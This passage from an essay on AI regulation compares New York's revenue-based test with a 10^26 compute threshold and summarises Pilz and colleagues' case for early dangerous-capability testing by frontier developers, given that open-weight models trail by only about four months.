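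New York's revenue test is easier to check than a training cost, and it places the heaviest duties on companies that can afford them. But revenue is a poor guide to capability. A new company with billions in investment and no sales could train the most capable model in the world without having to publish a risk plan. And because of the 10^26 threshold, the law imposes no duties for a model like Kimi K2.5, whatever its developer earns.

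Thresholds like these work better for monitoring the first developers to reach a capability than for tracking its spread. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the largest models, so they support closer oversight of the companies that train those models. They want the companies to test for dangers early and share the results, so that others can prepare defences before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. If models with released weights remain only about four months behind, others will have very little time to prepare.
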